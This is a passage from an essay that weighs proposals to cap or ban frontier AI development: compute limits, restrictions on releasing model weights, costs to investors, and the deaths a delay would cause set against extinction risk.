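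A rule that protects existing models also has to account for later improvements, or developers could exceed its limit with a model they already have. The lead that o1 had over GPT-4o, for example, came after pretraining. People can also get more out of a finished model by giving it longer to think or connecting it to other software. But a law that counts possible improvements may ban models in everyday use because of what they could become. Sanders and Casar's bill covers any system that someone could easily modify, which is partly why it might outlaw chatbots.

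Aguirre proposes capping the computing used to run a model as well as the computing used to train it. This would limit how much reasoning a single system could do, but it would be less effective against thousands of separate systems, each below the cap, that divided a large problem between them. Aguirre would count connected systems as one, so a regulator would have to decide when ordinary cooperation between programs became a forbidden system. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he also allows collections of tools that are very capable as a whole, provided people stay in control. That raises the same problem as Drexler's collection of services.

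Aguirre would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further. A small firm that wanted to run a strong model on its own computers might then have to rent access from a licensed company. Most people could still use AI, but they would have less choice of provider. Plan A would concentrate control further, since two governments would decide where nearly every advanced chip could go.

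### Who would pay for a limit

A cap would remove some of the profits that investors expect from frontier AI. Aguirre thinks the industry would remain enormous, because smaller models still need many chips and companies could spend their money improving and specialising those models. That is plausible for the industry as a whole. If a cap ended frontier training everywhere, the developer in Amodei's illustration would halve its computing bill and double its profit from $50 billion to $100 billion, as long as its customers kept paying the same.

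Under a fixed cap on AI capability, more companies would probably reach the cap each year, and competition would bring prices down towards the cost of running the models. Users would benefit, but investors and lenders who had counted on rapid growth would lose money. Developers that had committed to buying large amounts of computing power would have a strong reason to lobby against the cap. A cap that rose over time, as in Plan A, would leave them more to sell.

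Some opponents, including the founders of Mechanize, think any ban would fail because they expect restraint to break down whenever a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Proponents can answer that this advantage disappears if the main rivals stop together, and that the present supply of chips makes joint restraint unusually easy to check. Both points weaken over time if dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, because cheating becomes easier and the rivals can trust each other less.

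Others think a ban would do harm even if it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect drastic measures to make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the measures would concentrate control over AI in a few hands to avoid a danger that didn't exist. More people would also die during a delay if superintelligence could have cured diseases sooner. Aguirre calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone would still receive the benefits later, whereas a disaster could be permanent.

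The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime, about 60 million each year. If a superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million additional deaths, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. On that count, the delay prevents more deaths among them than it causes if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If a superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold is about 3.7 points. The case for delay would be stronger if the calculation included future generations and what weaker AI could achieve during the wait. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero would still reject the delay.

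Plan A's supporters expect to lose very little by waiting, because they expect AI below superintelligence to cure many diseases in the 2030s. But AI that useful would itself need restrictions. In Alexander's example, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, which might restart the arms race that the deal was meant to end. Plan A would therefore let companies use chatbots anywhere but confine AI-driven growth, such as AI-run factories, to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.
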